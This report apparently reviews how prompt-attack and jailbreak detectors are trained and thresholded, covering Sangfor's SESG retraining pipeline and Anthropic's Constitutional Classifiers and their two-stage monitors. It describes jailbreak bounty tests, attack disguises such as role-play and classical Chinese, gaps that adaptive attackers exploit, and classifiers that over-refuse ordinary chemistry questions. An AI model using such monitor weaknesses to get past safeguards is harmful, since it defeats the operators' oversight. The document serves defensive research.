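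Some operators might accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms. Shire and Kim tested this by choosing thresholds on the hard benign prompts themselves, which gives the detector an unrealistic advantage. DistilBERT could then reach a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on the combined set while catching 78.9 percent of attacks. For DeBERTa, Shire and Kim give 15.5 percent as the lowest false-alarm rate with at least half the attacks caught, but they also describe a threshold that reaches 10 percent while catching 92.2 percent of attacks. These figures cannot both be true of the same detector on the same prompts.

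The limit also applies only to detectors trained on this benchmark's data. Protect AI's detector, which Shire and Kim used without retraining, flagged 8.3 percent of the public prompts at its default threshold and caught 85.8 percent of the held-out attacks. But its F1 was 0.904, below the required 0.95, and it flagged 41.0 percent of the written prompts. Telling the public prompts from attacks is therefore possible, and the choice of training data probably explains part of the problem.

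Hashmi and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their email detector. With a loose threshold, one version flagged 27 percent of the examples in NotInject and caught every attack in a set from NVIDIA. With a strict threshold, it flagged less than 2 percent of NotInject but caught only 12 percent of the same attacks.

A false-positive rate of 10 percent is also a lenient target. *PromptShield* (2025) compares detectors at 0.1 percent, where its own detector catches 65 percent of attacks, although its benign prompts are not limited to hard ones. False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 93 percent of the prompts DeBERTa flagged would be harmless, even if all the benign prompts were as easy as the ordinary held-out ones.

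### Judging a curriculum on prompts like its training data

A developer who writes hard benign prompts for the last stage of a curriculum and tests the detector on a held-out portion of them can overestimate how well it handles unusual but harmless prompts. In the experiment by Shire and Kim, such a test would have shown false alarms almost disappearing, but this improvement largely failed to carry over to the public prompts. Pooling the two sources would also have been misleading, because the drop in false alarms from 38.3 to 18.4 percent came almost entirely from the written prompts.

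A test made this way is also useless for comparing schedules. After the additional training, DeBERTa raised an average of 0.6 false alarms on 600 written prompts, so no order of the same examples could do noticeably better. The public prompts leave plenty of room for improvement, but single runs on them are unreliable. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on them had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds, although its F1 hardly changed. The false-positive rates of two runs that differ only in seed would therefore be about 6 points apart on average, which a developer could easily mistake for the effect of a curriculum.

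Researchers ran into the same problem in earlier work on text classifiers. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses "aligned" test sets, made with the same kind of edit as the added training examples, and "unaligned" sets, made with other kinds. In these terms, the written prompts in PIDS-Bench are aligned with the 419 added examples and the public prompts are not.

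Attacks can cause the same problem as benign prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after training only on the others.

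False alarms and missed attacks both rose when the classifier was tested on datasets omitted from its training. It wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of emails from the company Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4 percent when it had not. For Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, missed attacks rose from 0.5 to 20.6 percent. These comparisons are approximate because the two tests used different samples from each dataset. Fomin also tried giving more weight to prompts from small datasets, but this slightly lowered accuracy on the omitted datasets.

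Shire and Kim did not test training order, so we don't know whether saving the 419 examples for a final stage would have changed the result on public prompts. Comparing that schedule with shuffled training would require several seeds for each schedule and a public collection that neither detector had seen.

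## Sangfor's guardrail: choosing hard and easy examples by the direction of the errors

A developer who retrains a detector for a new threat has to decide how many attacks and how many benign prompts to add. The security company Sangfor automates this decision in SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which it described in August 2026. SESG keeps every new example that is hard for the current detector, plus a smaller number of easy ones. It keeps proportionally more easy examples of the label that the detector already handles better.

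Sangfor's detector missed more attacks and raised more false alarms when trained on the hard examples alone than when trained on the full batch. Adding some easy examples brought both error rates back down to about the full-batch level.

### From a new threat to a batch of examples

SESG monitors the live traffic of Sangfor's detector, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. When a new kind of attack gets through, Sangfor's security staff confirm it, describe the line between harmful and harmless, and collect at least 30 real examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples that share a form or a subject.

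In the gambling batch, for example, a harmful prompt asks which of two betting plans is more scientific for a dice game, and a benign one asks how banks can detect illegal money flows. In the role-play batch, a harmful prompt tells the model to play a drug and advertise itself to new users, and a benign one tells it to play a Roman fire chief directing an evacuation. As in WildJailbreak, the disguised benign prompts keep the detector from treating the disguise as a sign of an attack.

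Another language model checks the labels, using separate instructions for each label. It checks examples labelled harmful for innocent look-alikes, such as a warning against gambling, and examples labelled benign for betting advice presented as neutral analysis. Sangfor found that a general question about whether a text is harmful tends to get the same answer for both kinds of text.

### The rule for hard examples

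The current detector judges each remaining example eight times, with enough randomness that its verdicts can differ. Its first output token is the verdict, and the probability of that token serves as its confidence. An example c is hard if

e(c) ≥ 1 or p̄(c) ≤ 0.8,

where e(c) is the number of wrong verdicts and p̄(c) is the mean confidence over the eight attempts. All other examples are easy. Four invented prompts show how this works.

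| Prompt | Label | Wrong verdicts | Mean confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which staking plan is best for a dice game? | Harmful | 8 | 0.98 | Hard |
| How can I mark cards without being noticed? | Harmful | 1 | 0.84 | Hard |
| Explain betting odds for a probability lecture | Benign | 0 | 0.78 | Hard |
| When did Nevada legalise casinos? | Benign | 0 | 0.97 | Easy |

Most hard examples qualify through the condition on wrong verdicts. A detector that gives the right verdict with a probability of 0.95 still has a 34 percent chance of making at least one error in eight attempts, so about a third of such examples count as hard. The condition on confidence adds only examples where the probability is 0.8 or less and all eight verdicts are right, which happens at most 17 percent of the time for such examples. "Hard" is therefore a broad category, which covered 52 percent of the gambling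 batch and 42 percent of the role-play batch.

SESG keeps examples like the first prompt in the table, which the detector always gets wrong. GuardReasoner drops such examples, and Ilin and colleagues discard the 20% of their data with the highest loss as probable noise. Because SESG keeps them, it depends heavily on the earlier label check.

### How many easy examples to keep

For each label, SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds randomly chosen easy ones. It adds half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label that the detector handles better, and a quarter as many for the other. If a label has too few easy examples, SESG uses all of them.

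Suppose a batch has 24 harmful and 24 benign prompts about gambling, and the current detector tends to let gambling prompts through. Of the harmful prompts, 16 are hard and 8 are easy. Of the benign prompts, 4 are hard and 20 are easy. The detector does better on the benign prompts, so SESG keeps 2 easy benign prompts, half the number of hard ones, and 4 easy harmful prompts, a quarter of the number of hard ones.

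| Selection | Harmful | Benign | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 24 | 24 | 48 | 50% |
| Hard only | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| SESG's rates | 16 + 4 | 4 + 2 | 26 | 77% |
| Reversed rates | 16 + 8 | 4 + 1 | 29 | 83% |

Hard examples come mostly from the label that the detector gets wrong, so a set with only hard examples overrepresents that label. Sangfor describes the easy examples as a way to offset this imbalance, but their effect is small. For any batch, the rule multiplies the ratio between the two labels by 1.25/1.5, which reduces it by a sixth, here from 4 to 3.3. The easy examples also reinforce what the detector has already learned.

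### Hard examples alone made both errors worse

Sangfor compared the selections on gambling and role-play, where its original detector made opposite errors. The detector missed more than half of the gambling prompts and flagged two thirds of the benign role-play prompts. The table gives true-positive rates (TPR) and false-positive rates (FPR) in percent, with the number of new training examples.

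| Training on the new batch | Gambling: examples | TPR | FPR | Role-play: examples | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | – | 42.58 | 17.79 | – | 97.38 | 66.87 |
| Full batch | 4,000 | 96.92 | 2.01 | 4,000 | 97.62 | 1.40 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 89.92 | 8.77 | 1,674 | 89.37 | 3.11 |
| Reversed rates | 2,980 | 96.64 | 8.02 | 2,368 | 95.32 | 1.40 |
| SESG's rates | 2,740 | 98.88 | 1.50 | 2,235 | 97.70 | 1.71 |

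On gambling, the detector trained only on hard examples missed 36 of 357 attacks and raised 35 false alarms on 399 benign prompts, compared with 11 and 8 after training on the full batch. On role-play, it missed 134 of 1,260 attacks and raised 20 false alarms on 643 benign prompts, compared with 30 and 9.

A different threshold could not produce this pattern, because missed attacks and false alarms both increased. The version trained on hard examples alone therefore has a worse error curve than the other version in this range. Most of the differences are too large to come from the limited size of the test sets. The rise from 9 to 20 false alarms on role-play is the least certain.

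Compared with the original detector, hard-only training looks more like a trade-off on role-play, where false alarms fell from 430 to 20 but missed attacks rose from 33 to 134. Most of the hard role-play examples were benign, so training on them alone may have biased the detector towards classifying role-play as harmless. On gambling, hard-only training reduced both types of error relative to the original detector.

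Sangfor's results for the role-play detector trained only on hard examples are inconsistent. The published F1 and true-positive rate are both 89.37, but with 1,260 attacks and 643 benign prompts, the published rates give an F1 of about 93.6. The same calculation reproduces every other F1 in the comparison to within 0.05 points, so someone probably copied one number into the wrong column. If the F1 is wrong, dropping the easy role-play examples lowered F1 by about 5 points, not the 9 that Sangfor reports. If the true-positive rate is wrong, the detector caught only about 82 percent of the attacks. Either way, hard-only training remains the worst of the four selections.

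### What SESG's rates gain over the full batch

Training with SESG's rates gave almost the same results as training on the full batch. The detector missed seven fewer gambling attacks and raised two fewer false alarms. On role-play, it missed one fewer attack and raised two more false alarms. Sangfor reports one run for each version, and differences this small could easily come from chance.

The clear gain is that the detector reached this level with 1,260 fewer new examples on gambling and 1,765 fewer on role-play. How much this reduces training depends on the size of the rest of the training set. Sangfor trained its original detector on about 200,000 examples. If each retraining still includes them, the rule removes less than 1 percent of the training set per round. Training took about six hours on eight H100 processors, which suggests that the original examples are still included, since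 a 1.7-billion-parameter model would get through a few thousand short prompts much faster.

Sangfor also did not train on 2,740 randomly chosen examples from the gambling batch. Such a set would contain hard and easy examples in their natural proportions and might have worked just as well. Without this control, the results support keeping easy examples but do not show that the detector's mistakes are the best basis for choosing them.

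### How many easy examples each label had

The published totals are enough to work out what the training sets contained. Let w be the number of hard examples with the label that the detector handles worse, and s the number with the other label. For gambling,

w + s = 2,080 and 0.25w + 0.5s = 2,740 − 2,080 = 660,

which gives w = 1,520 hard attacks and s = 560 hard benign prompts. With reversed rates, the set should then have 2,080 + 760 + 140 = 2,980 examples, which matches the published total. The same method gives 1,104 hard benign prompts and 570 hard attacks for role-play. The next table sets the number of easy examples with each label beside the corresponding error.

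| Batch and selection | Easy attacks | Missed attacks | Easy benign prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, hard only | 0 | 10.1% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Gambling, SESG's rates | 380 | 1.1% | 280 | 1.5% |
| Gambling, reversed rates | 760 | 3.4% | 140 | 8.0% |
| Role-play, hard only | 0 | 10.6% | 0 | 3.1% |
| Role-play, SESG's rates | 285 | 2.3% | 276 | 1.7% |
| Role-play, reversed rates | 142 | 4.7% | 552 | 1.4% |

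Missed attacks were highest when the training set had no easy attacks, and false alarms were highest when it had no easy benign prompts. Reversing the rates most hurt the label with fewer hard examples, because that label then had few examples of any kind. This fits Sangfor's claim that the direction of the sampling matters more than the exact rates.

But one effect is suspiciously large. When SESG's rates replaced the reversed rates, false alarms fell from 32 to 6, although the gambling set gained only 140 benign prompts and lost 380 attacks. That is a small difference in a training set that may contain more than 200,000 examples. Some of the drop could be variation between training runs. In PIDS-Bench, false alarms varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed. The share of attacks in the gambling set also fell from 77 to 69 percent, and such a change can shift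 a detector's scores.

### Hard examples alone in other kinds of training

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether hard examples are enough. In machine translation, training on them alone can work best. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that a model required to use prescribed technical terms translated 78.7 percent of them correctly when trained only on easy sentences and 89.9 percent when trained only on hard ones, with the same amount of data. Making a quarter of the sentences hard gave 71 percent of that gain. For German, a set that was three-quarters hard did slightly better than one that was entirely hard.

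The lack of "attack" and "benign" labels in translation data may explain the result, because choosing hard sentences cannot upset the balance between those labels as it can in detection. The easy and hard sentences had also passed the same quality checks.

The effect of hard examples also depends on the training objective. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes image classifiers trained on either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training worked about equally well on both sets. Adversarial training, which also teaches the classifier to withstand altered images, failed on the hard set.

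When small language models learn mathematics through GRPO, training on the hardest problems can reduce performance, even if the training set also includes easy ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0 percent of problems at the second-highest difficulty level after training on the three lowest levels, but only 24.9 percent after training on all five. Training on a random subset the same size as the easy set gave a worse result than training on the full set, so shorter training does not explain the improvement.

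When hard examples harm performance, wrong labels are an obvious possible explanation. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tests this for preference tuning, in which a chat model learns to favour one answer over another. Reversing the preferences in the hardest 40 percent of the examples did not prevent the decline in performance. This is evidence against widespread labelling errors, but the test is crude. If only a quarter of the labels were wrong, reversing them all would have made the other three quarters wrong. Mixing random examples into every batch did not help either. Easy examples did help in Sangfor's experiment, so the two declines may have different causes.

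Sangfor removed the easy examples of both labels and found that performance fell on both attacks and benign prompts. Gupta and colleagues instead found that training on the hardest attacks made chat models safer but more likely to refuse harmless prompts. However, they ranked only the attacks and alternated them with a fixed set of benign prompts, so their result is weak evidence of what happens when a detector is trained without easy benign prompts.

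In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter detector from Ant Digital Technologies, leaving out the easy examples after the first stage. They first fine-tune it on about 812,000 examples and then have it judge each one three times. They skip the examples it gets right every time, use those it gets wrong every time for more supervised training with written reasoning, and use those with mixed verdicts for DPO. GuardReasoner, by contrast, gives no extra training on examples the model always gets wrong.

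Three attempts are a weaker test than Sangfor's eight. A detector that judges a prompt correctly 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of getting three out of three right, compared with 17 percent for eight out of eight. DT-Guard would therefore skip about half of the prompts like this as already learned. Its average F1 on ten sets of prompts was 0.886, compared with 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, but these are finished detectors trained on different data, so the difference doesn't show whether skipping the easy examples helped.

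### Correction with GRPO

After supervised training, SESG uses the new version's F1 to decide what happens next:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates a new batch. After a second failure, people take over.
- If F1 is at least 95, and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points, it deploys the new version.
- In all other cases, it applies GRPO and tests the detector again.

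Because F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score, detectors with quite different error rates can pass this rule. On the role-play test set, a detector that caught every attack could flag 132 of the 643 benign prompts, or 20.5 percent, and still have an F1 of 95. A detector with no false alarms could miss 9.5 percent of the attacks and have the same F1. An operator with strict limits on false alarms would need a separate condition for them.

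The GRPO stage uses examples from all the rounds so far. The reward depends mainly on whether the verdict is right, and missed attacks are penalised more than false alarms. Each penalty is also scaled by how often the detector gets that example wrong, so persistent errors should count most. Smaller terms reward correct formatting.

However, these penalties may have almost no effect with the standard GRPO formula, for the same reason the size of MrGuard's language bonus barely mattered. A prompt has only one label, so its wrong answers are either all missed attacks or all false alarms. If six of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, the two wrong ones get an advantage of −1.73 whether their reward is −1 or −4.

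The size of the penalty matters only if the formatting terms also vary or the developers change the formula. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) changes it by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which preserves differences in penalty size. Sangfor does not specify which version of the formula it used.

SESG needed GRPO in two of six rounds. In the first of these, on attacks rewritten in classical Chinese, GRPO raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65. The second was the role-play round. The table shows F1 before that round, after supervised training, and after GRPO.

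| Threat | Before the round | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 95.23 | 93.76 | 96.41 |
| False claims about territory | 99.36 | 97.62 | 98.99 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.61 | 97.59 | 99.21 |
| Gambling | 98.61 | 97.03 | 99.03 |
| Role-play | 87.33 | 93.46 | 98.44 |
| Mathematical symbols (no training yet) | 66.61 | 73.19 | 68.67 |

Supervised training on role-play lowered the score on all four earlier threats by 1.5 to 2 points, and GRPO recovered most or all of each loss. In the last row, supervised training improved the detector on attacks written as equations, even though it had never seen any, and GRPO removed more than two thirds of that gain. GRPO training on known threats may have made the detector worse at handling an unknown one, though this is one result from a single run.

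GRPO also gave the detector three more passes through the data. Sangfor did not try the same amount of additional supervised training, so the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the reward. It also did not publish separate error rates from before and after GRPO. The finished role-play detector flagged only 1.71 percent of benign prompts, so a heavier penalty for missed attacks did not lead to widespread false alarms in that detector.

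It can do so elsewhere. Khosravi and colleagues trained 12 language models to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient, then applied GRPO with a reward designed to catch risks that supervised training had missed. The share of unsafe prescriptions caught rose in ten of the 12 models. The false-positive rate rose in seven and fell in five:

| Model | Unsafe cases caught, before | After | False alarms, before | After |
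|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3% | 98.4% | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% | 98.4% | 15.4% | 40.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 97.9% | 98.2% | 26.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% | 95.5% | 24.6% | 12.9% |

The same reward therefore made some models more likely to flag a case and others less likely, so a developer could not predict from the reward alone which way a given model would shift.

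The choice of data for GRPO may also matter. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guard model that flagged harmless inputs more often after heavy supervised training. Its developers then applied GRPO to a separate set of examples, because a model can earn high rewards on examples it has already memorised. SESG instead reuses its supervised training examples for GRPO.

### Six threats in production

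Sangfor put its original detector into use on 30 March 2026. By June, SESG had handled 15 new threats and produced a successful update for 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed twice to produce a working update for it, and the case went to the security staff. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours to handle each threat by hand, and had managed at most three or four threats a month.

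The table covers the six threats for which Sangfor published results.

| Threat | Test attacks | Test benign prompts | F1, original | F1 after its own round | F1 after all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 1,039 | 898 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 | 1,795 | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 | 56 | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
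| Gambling | 357 | 399 | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 1,260 | 643 | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical symbols | 413 | 497 | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The detector kept what it had learned in earlier rounds, as expected, since each version trains on all the accumulated data. AdaptiveGuard, which looks for prompts unlike its training data, flagged none of the prompts with false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice. Those prompts look ordinary apart from their new content.

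The low starting scores exaggerate the improvement, because Sangfor built the test sets largely from attacks that its detector had missed and harmless prompts that it had wrongly flagged in live traffic. The original false-positive rate of 67 percent on role-play is therefore not the share of customers' harmless role-play that the detector blocked. The comparison between ways of selecting training examples is fairer, because Sangfor tested every version on the same prompts and kept those prompts out of training.

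The sets also differ greatly in size. The near-perfect F1 on physical safety was measured on just 184 prompts. Only 56 of those are benign, so one false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 1.8 points.

The guardrail was also tested on attacks from three published methods, which do not depend on Sangfor's traffic. These test sets contain only attacks, so the share missed can be calculated directly from F1. Over the six rounds, missed attacks fell from about 40 to 11 percent for a classical Chinese method, from 30 to 6 percent for a role-play method, and from 44 to 14 percent for a method based on formal logic. On six general test sets, F1 rose on five and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth. False alarms are not reported separately for either group of tests.

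Sangfor repeated the six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and again reached an F1 above 95 on every new threat. This is good evidence that the whole procedure works on more than one model. However, Sangfor tested the selection of hard and easy examples only on its 1.7-billion-parameter detector and on two of the six threats. That test varied which examples entered the training set but not their order, so it is unknown whether SESG would do better if it trained on the easy ones first.

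## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the choice of a threshold

Sangfor approves each new version of its detector by F1, which sets no separate limit on false alarms. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, first set limits on false alarms and then chose the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. With Anthropic's first prototype, Claude refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. A version tested in December 2025 flagged 0.05 percent. It also needed far less computing power, because it runs its more computationally demanding check only on conversations that a lighter check selects.

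The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how rare attacks are, so other operators can't simply copy Anthropic's. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a prompt that scores 0.99 on a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts may have only a 9 percent chance of being an attack.

### Training data from a written list of topics

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors meant only to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data starts from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in plain language. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. A language model without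 safety training writes requests and answers on each topic, and automated tools then translate them, paraphrase them or add known jailbreaks. The training set also includes ordinary harmless text.

One classifier checks the prompt, as the other detectors in this report do. Another checks Claude's answer as Claude generates it and can stop it partway through.

The permitted topics closest to the forbidden ones supply hard benign prompts. The training set already contained ordinary harmless text, but adding examples of the permitted topics improved robustness to attacks by more than 40 percent. This is probably because Sharma and colleagues choose thresholds by the false-alarm rate. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry lower scores can use a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate, so it catches attacks it would otherwise miss.

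Benign examples can also be too similar to attacks. For some versions of the classifiers, a language model generated new attacks and benign prompts to go with them. In preliminary experiments, these benign prompts resembled the forbidden topics so closely that they made the training data noisier, and the researchers left this material out of the chemical-weapons version.

All of these are choices about composition. The one schedule Sharma and colleagues describe gradually changes the answer classifier's loss function and doesn't sort examples by difficulty.

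### From 44 percent of traffic to less than 2 percent

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. But the prototype also refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so the result does not show how well a usable detector would resist jailbreaks.

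An improved version for the same kinds of weapon refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. Sharma and colleagues had expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds, made the training text more varied and switched to a smaller underlying model, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. A higher threshold cannot explain the whole drop, because the new version also let fewer attacks through on a sample of the participants' prompts. However, that comparison favours the new version, because the participants had written those prompts to attack the prototype.

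Another version covered only chemical weapons. To set its thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs;
- at most 5 percent false alarms on single messages from WildChat;
- at most 5 points more false alarms on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

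In an automated test with unfamiliar jailbreaks, this system stopped 95 percent of attacks, while Claude alone stopped 14 percent. The system required 23.7 percent more computation and raised the refusal rate on Claude's traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points.

### Turning costs into a threshold

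Anthropic's limits leave the costs of the two errors unstated. An operator who can estimate those costs can calculate a threshold directly. Let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack, c_FN the cost of missing an attack and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. Letting the prompt through costs p · c_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) · c_FP. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when

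p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

| Cost of a missed attack, in false alarms | Flag at a probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

The common default of 0.5 is therefore right only if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful. The rule also requires p to be a real probability for the operator's own traffic, and a detector's score often isn't one.

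An operator may also be able to send prompts to a human reviewer. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 10, a missed attack as 90 and a review as 2, and that reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a prompt is an attack, the expected loss is 90p from allowing it and 10(1 − p) from blocking it. Without reviewers, the operator should block prompts when p is above 0.1. With reviewers, review is the best choice when both expected losses are more than 2, so the operator should allow prompts when p is below about 0.02, block them when p is above 0.8 and review the rest.

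### When one prompt in a thousand is an attack

Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks. A detector that catches 97 percent of attacks and flags 2 percent of benign prompts would catch 970 attacks and wrongly flag 19,980 benign prompts. The table compares this with two ways of lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False flags | Share of flags that are attacks |
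|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% caught, 2% false alarms | 970 | 30 | 19,980 | 4.6% |
| Better detector: 97% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 970 | 30 | 999 | 49% |
| Higher threshold: 80% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

The higher threshold avoids 18,981 false alarms but misses 170 more attacks. It is worth using if a missed attack is less than about 112 times as bad as a false alarm.

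0DIN, a company that pays researchers to report jailbreaks, gives similar figures for its detector, SusFactor. At a threshold of 0.5, SusFactor caught 88 percent of the attacks in one test and flagged 9 percent of the benign prompts. If 1 percent of prompts were attacks, only about 9 percent of its flags would be correct. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the share would fall to about 1 percent. A higher threshold would help, and 0DIN calls it the only remedy, but the second row of the table shows that a better detector would help too. A second check on the flagged prompts would also help.

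### Correcting for the share of attacks in training

Detectors usually train on far more attacks than they will meet in use, which inflates their scores. If π is the share of attacks in real traffic and π_train the share in training, the correction is

real odds = score odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)],

where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p).

Suppose a detector trained on half attacks and half benign prompts gives a prompt a score of 0.99, and that this score is accurate for the training mix. The odds that the prompt is an attack would then be 99 to 1 in that mix. If only 1 in 1,000 prompts in real traffic is an attack, the prior odds drop from 1 to 1 to 1 to 999. The odds for this prompt become 99/999, which is a probability of about 0.09.

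The correction greatly changes the score threshold. If a missed attack is as bad as 99 false alarms, the operator should flag prompts that have at least a 0.01 real probability of being attacks. For this detector, that means a score of at least 0.91. An operator who applied 0.01 directly to the scores would flag prompts with about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being attacks.

The relevant share of attacks is their effective share in training, which may differ from a simple count. Attacks make up 28 percent of SusFactor's training examples, but 0DIN also weights the two classes differently in the loss and samples the attacks it collected itself more often. A detector trained with a curriculum may have adapted to the mix in the last stage rather than the average over all stages.

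The formula also assumes that attacks and benign prompts each look as they did in training, and that only their proportions change. It does not change how prompts rank, so it cannot help with benign prompts that score as high as real attacks, as many did in PIDS-Bench.

### A cheap check before a stronger one

A second check can remove false flags while missing fewer attacks than a higher threshold would. Suppose a stronger detector re-examines the 20,950 prompts flagged at the 2 percent rate. If it confirms 98 percent of the attacks and clears 95 percent of the benign prompts, about 951 detected attacks and 999 false flags remain. The stronger detector takes more compute, but it runs on only 2.1 percent of the traffic. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, since a second detector that relied on the same misleading words would confirm most of the false flags.

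*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied this idea. Anthropic first replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but used 50 percent more compute. Anthropic then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it and sent only the conversations that this one flagged, about 10 percent of traffic, to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the pair uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77 percent of that.

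The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude already produces internally while it answers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The first check therefore adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag it. The system flags 0.05 percent of all traffic, so the second step clears more than 99 percent of the conversations it receives.

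The probe's training uses weighting in an unusual way. Each conversation has one label, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to be suspicious of the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the loss at position t by

w_t ∝ exp(z̄_t / τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Positions that look harmless to the probe count for little. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm counts heavily, which suits a system where one alarm stops the whole answer. Both the averaging and the weighting reduced the success rate of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

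The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that extracted answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
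| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Computation falls about 40-fold from the second row to the last, although a newer classifier and faster software account for a factor of about 3. Refusals fell less than the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues suggests. They contrast 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but the earlier figure measured the added refusals from a chemical-weapons classifier in a small sample. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073 percent, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

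The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it looks in the table. Even if the final system were exactly as easy to breach as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious breach almost half the time. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. No attacker breached the final system on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The small-then-larger system had also passed that test, but experts outside the reward programme later found jailbreaks that worked across its questions. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks understates how often a detector misses attacks from people who adapt to it.

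A two-step system cannot catch an attack that the first step lets through. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a detector from Alibaba that reads the internal states of the model it protects and passes flagged text to a separate reasoning model. On a jailbreak test, the second step raised precision and left recall unchanged. But the published percentages correspond to only 40 harmful prompts and 22 harmful answers, and the second step removed just two false alarms. In a larger and more convincing test on answers to everyday instructions, the share blocked fell from 0.215 to 0.056 percent, or from about 61 answers to 16.

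### Who bears the false alarms

A small group of users can face many false alarms even when the average refusal rate is low. The chemical-weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4 percent in addition to the 3.6 percent that Claude refused on its own. If chemistry made up 1 percent of an operator's traffic, a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent among chemists would add only 0.034 percentage points to the overall rate.

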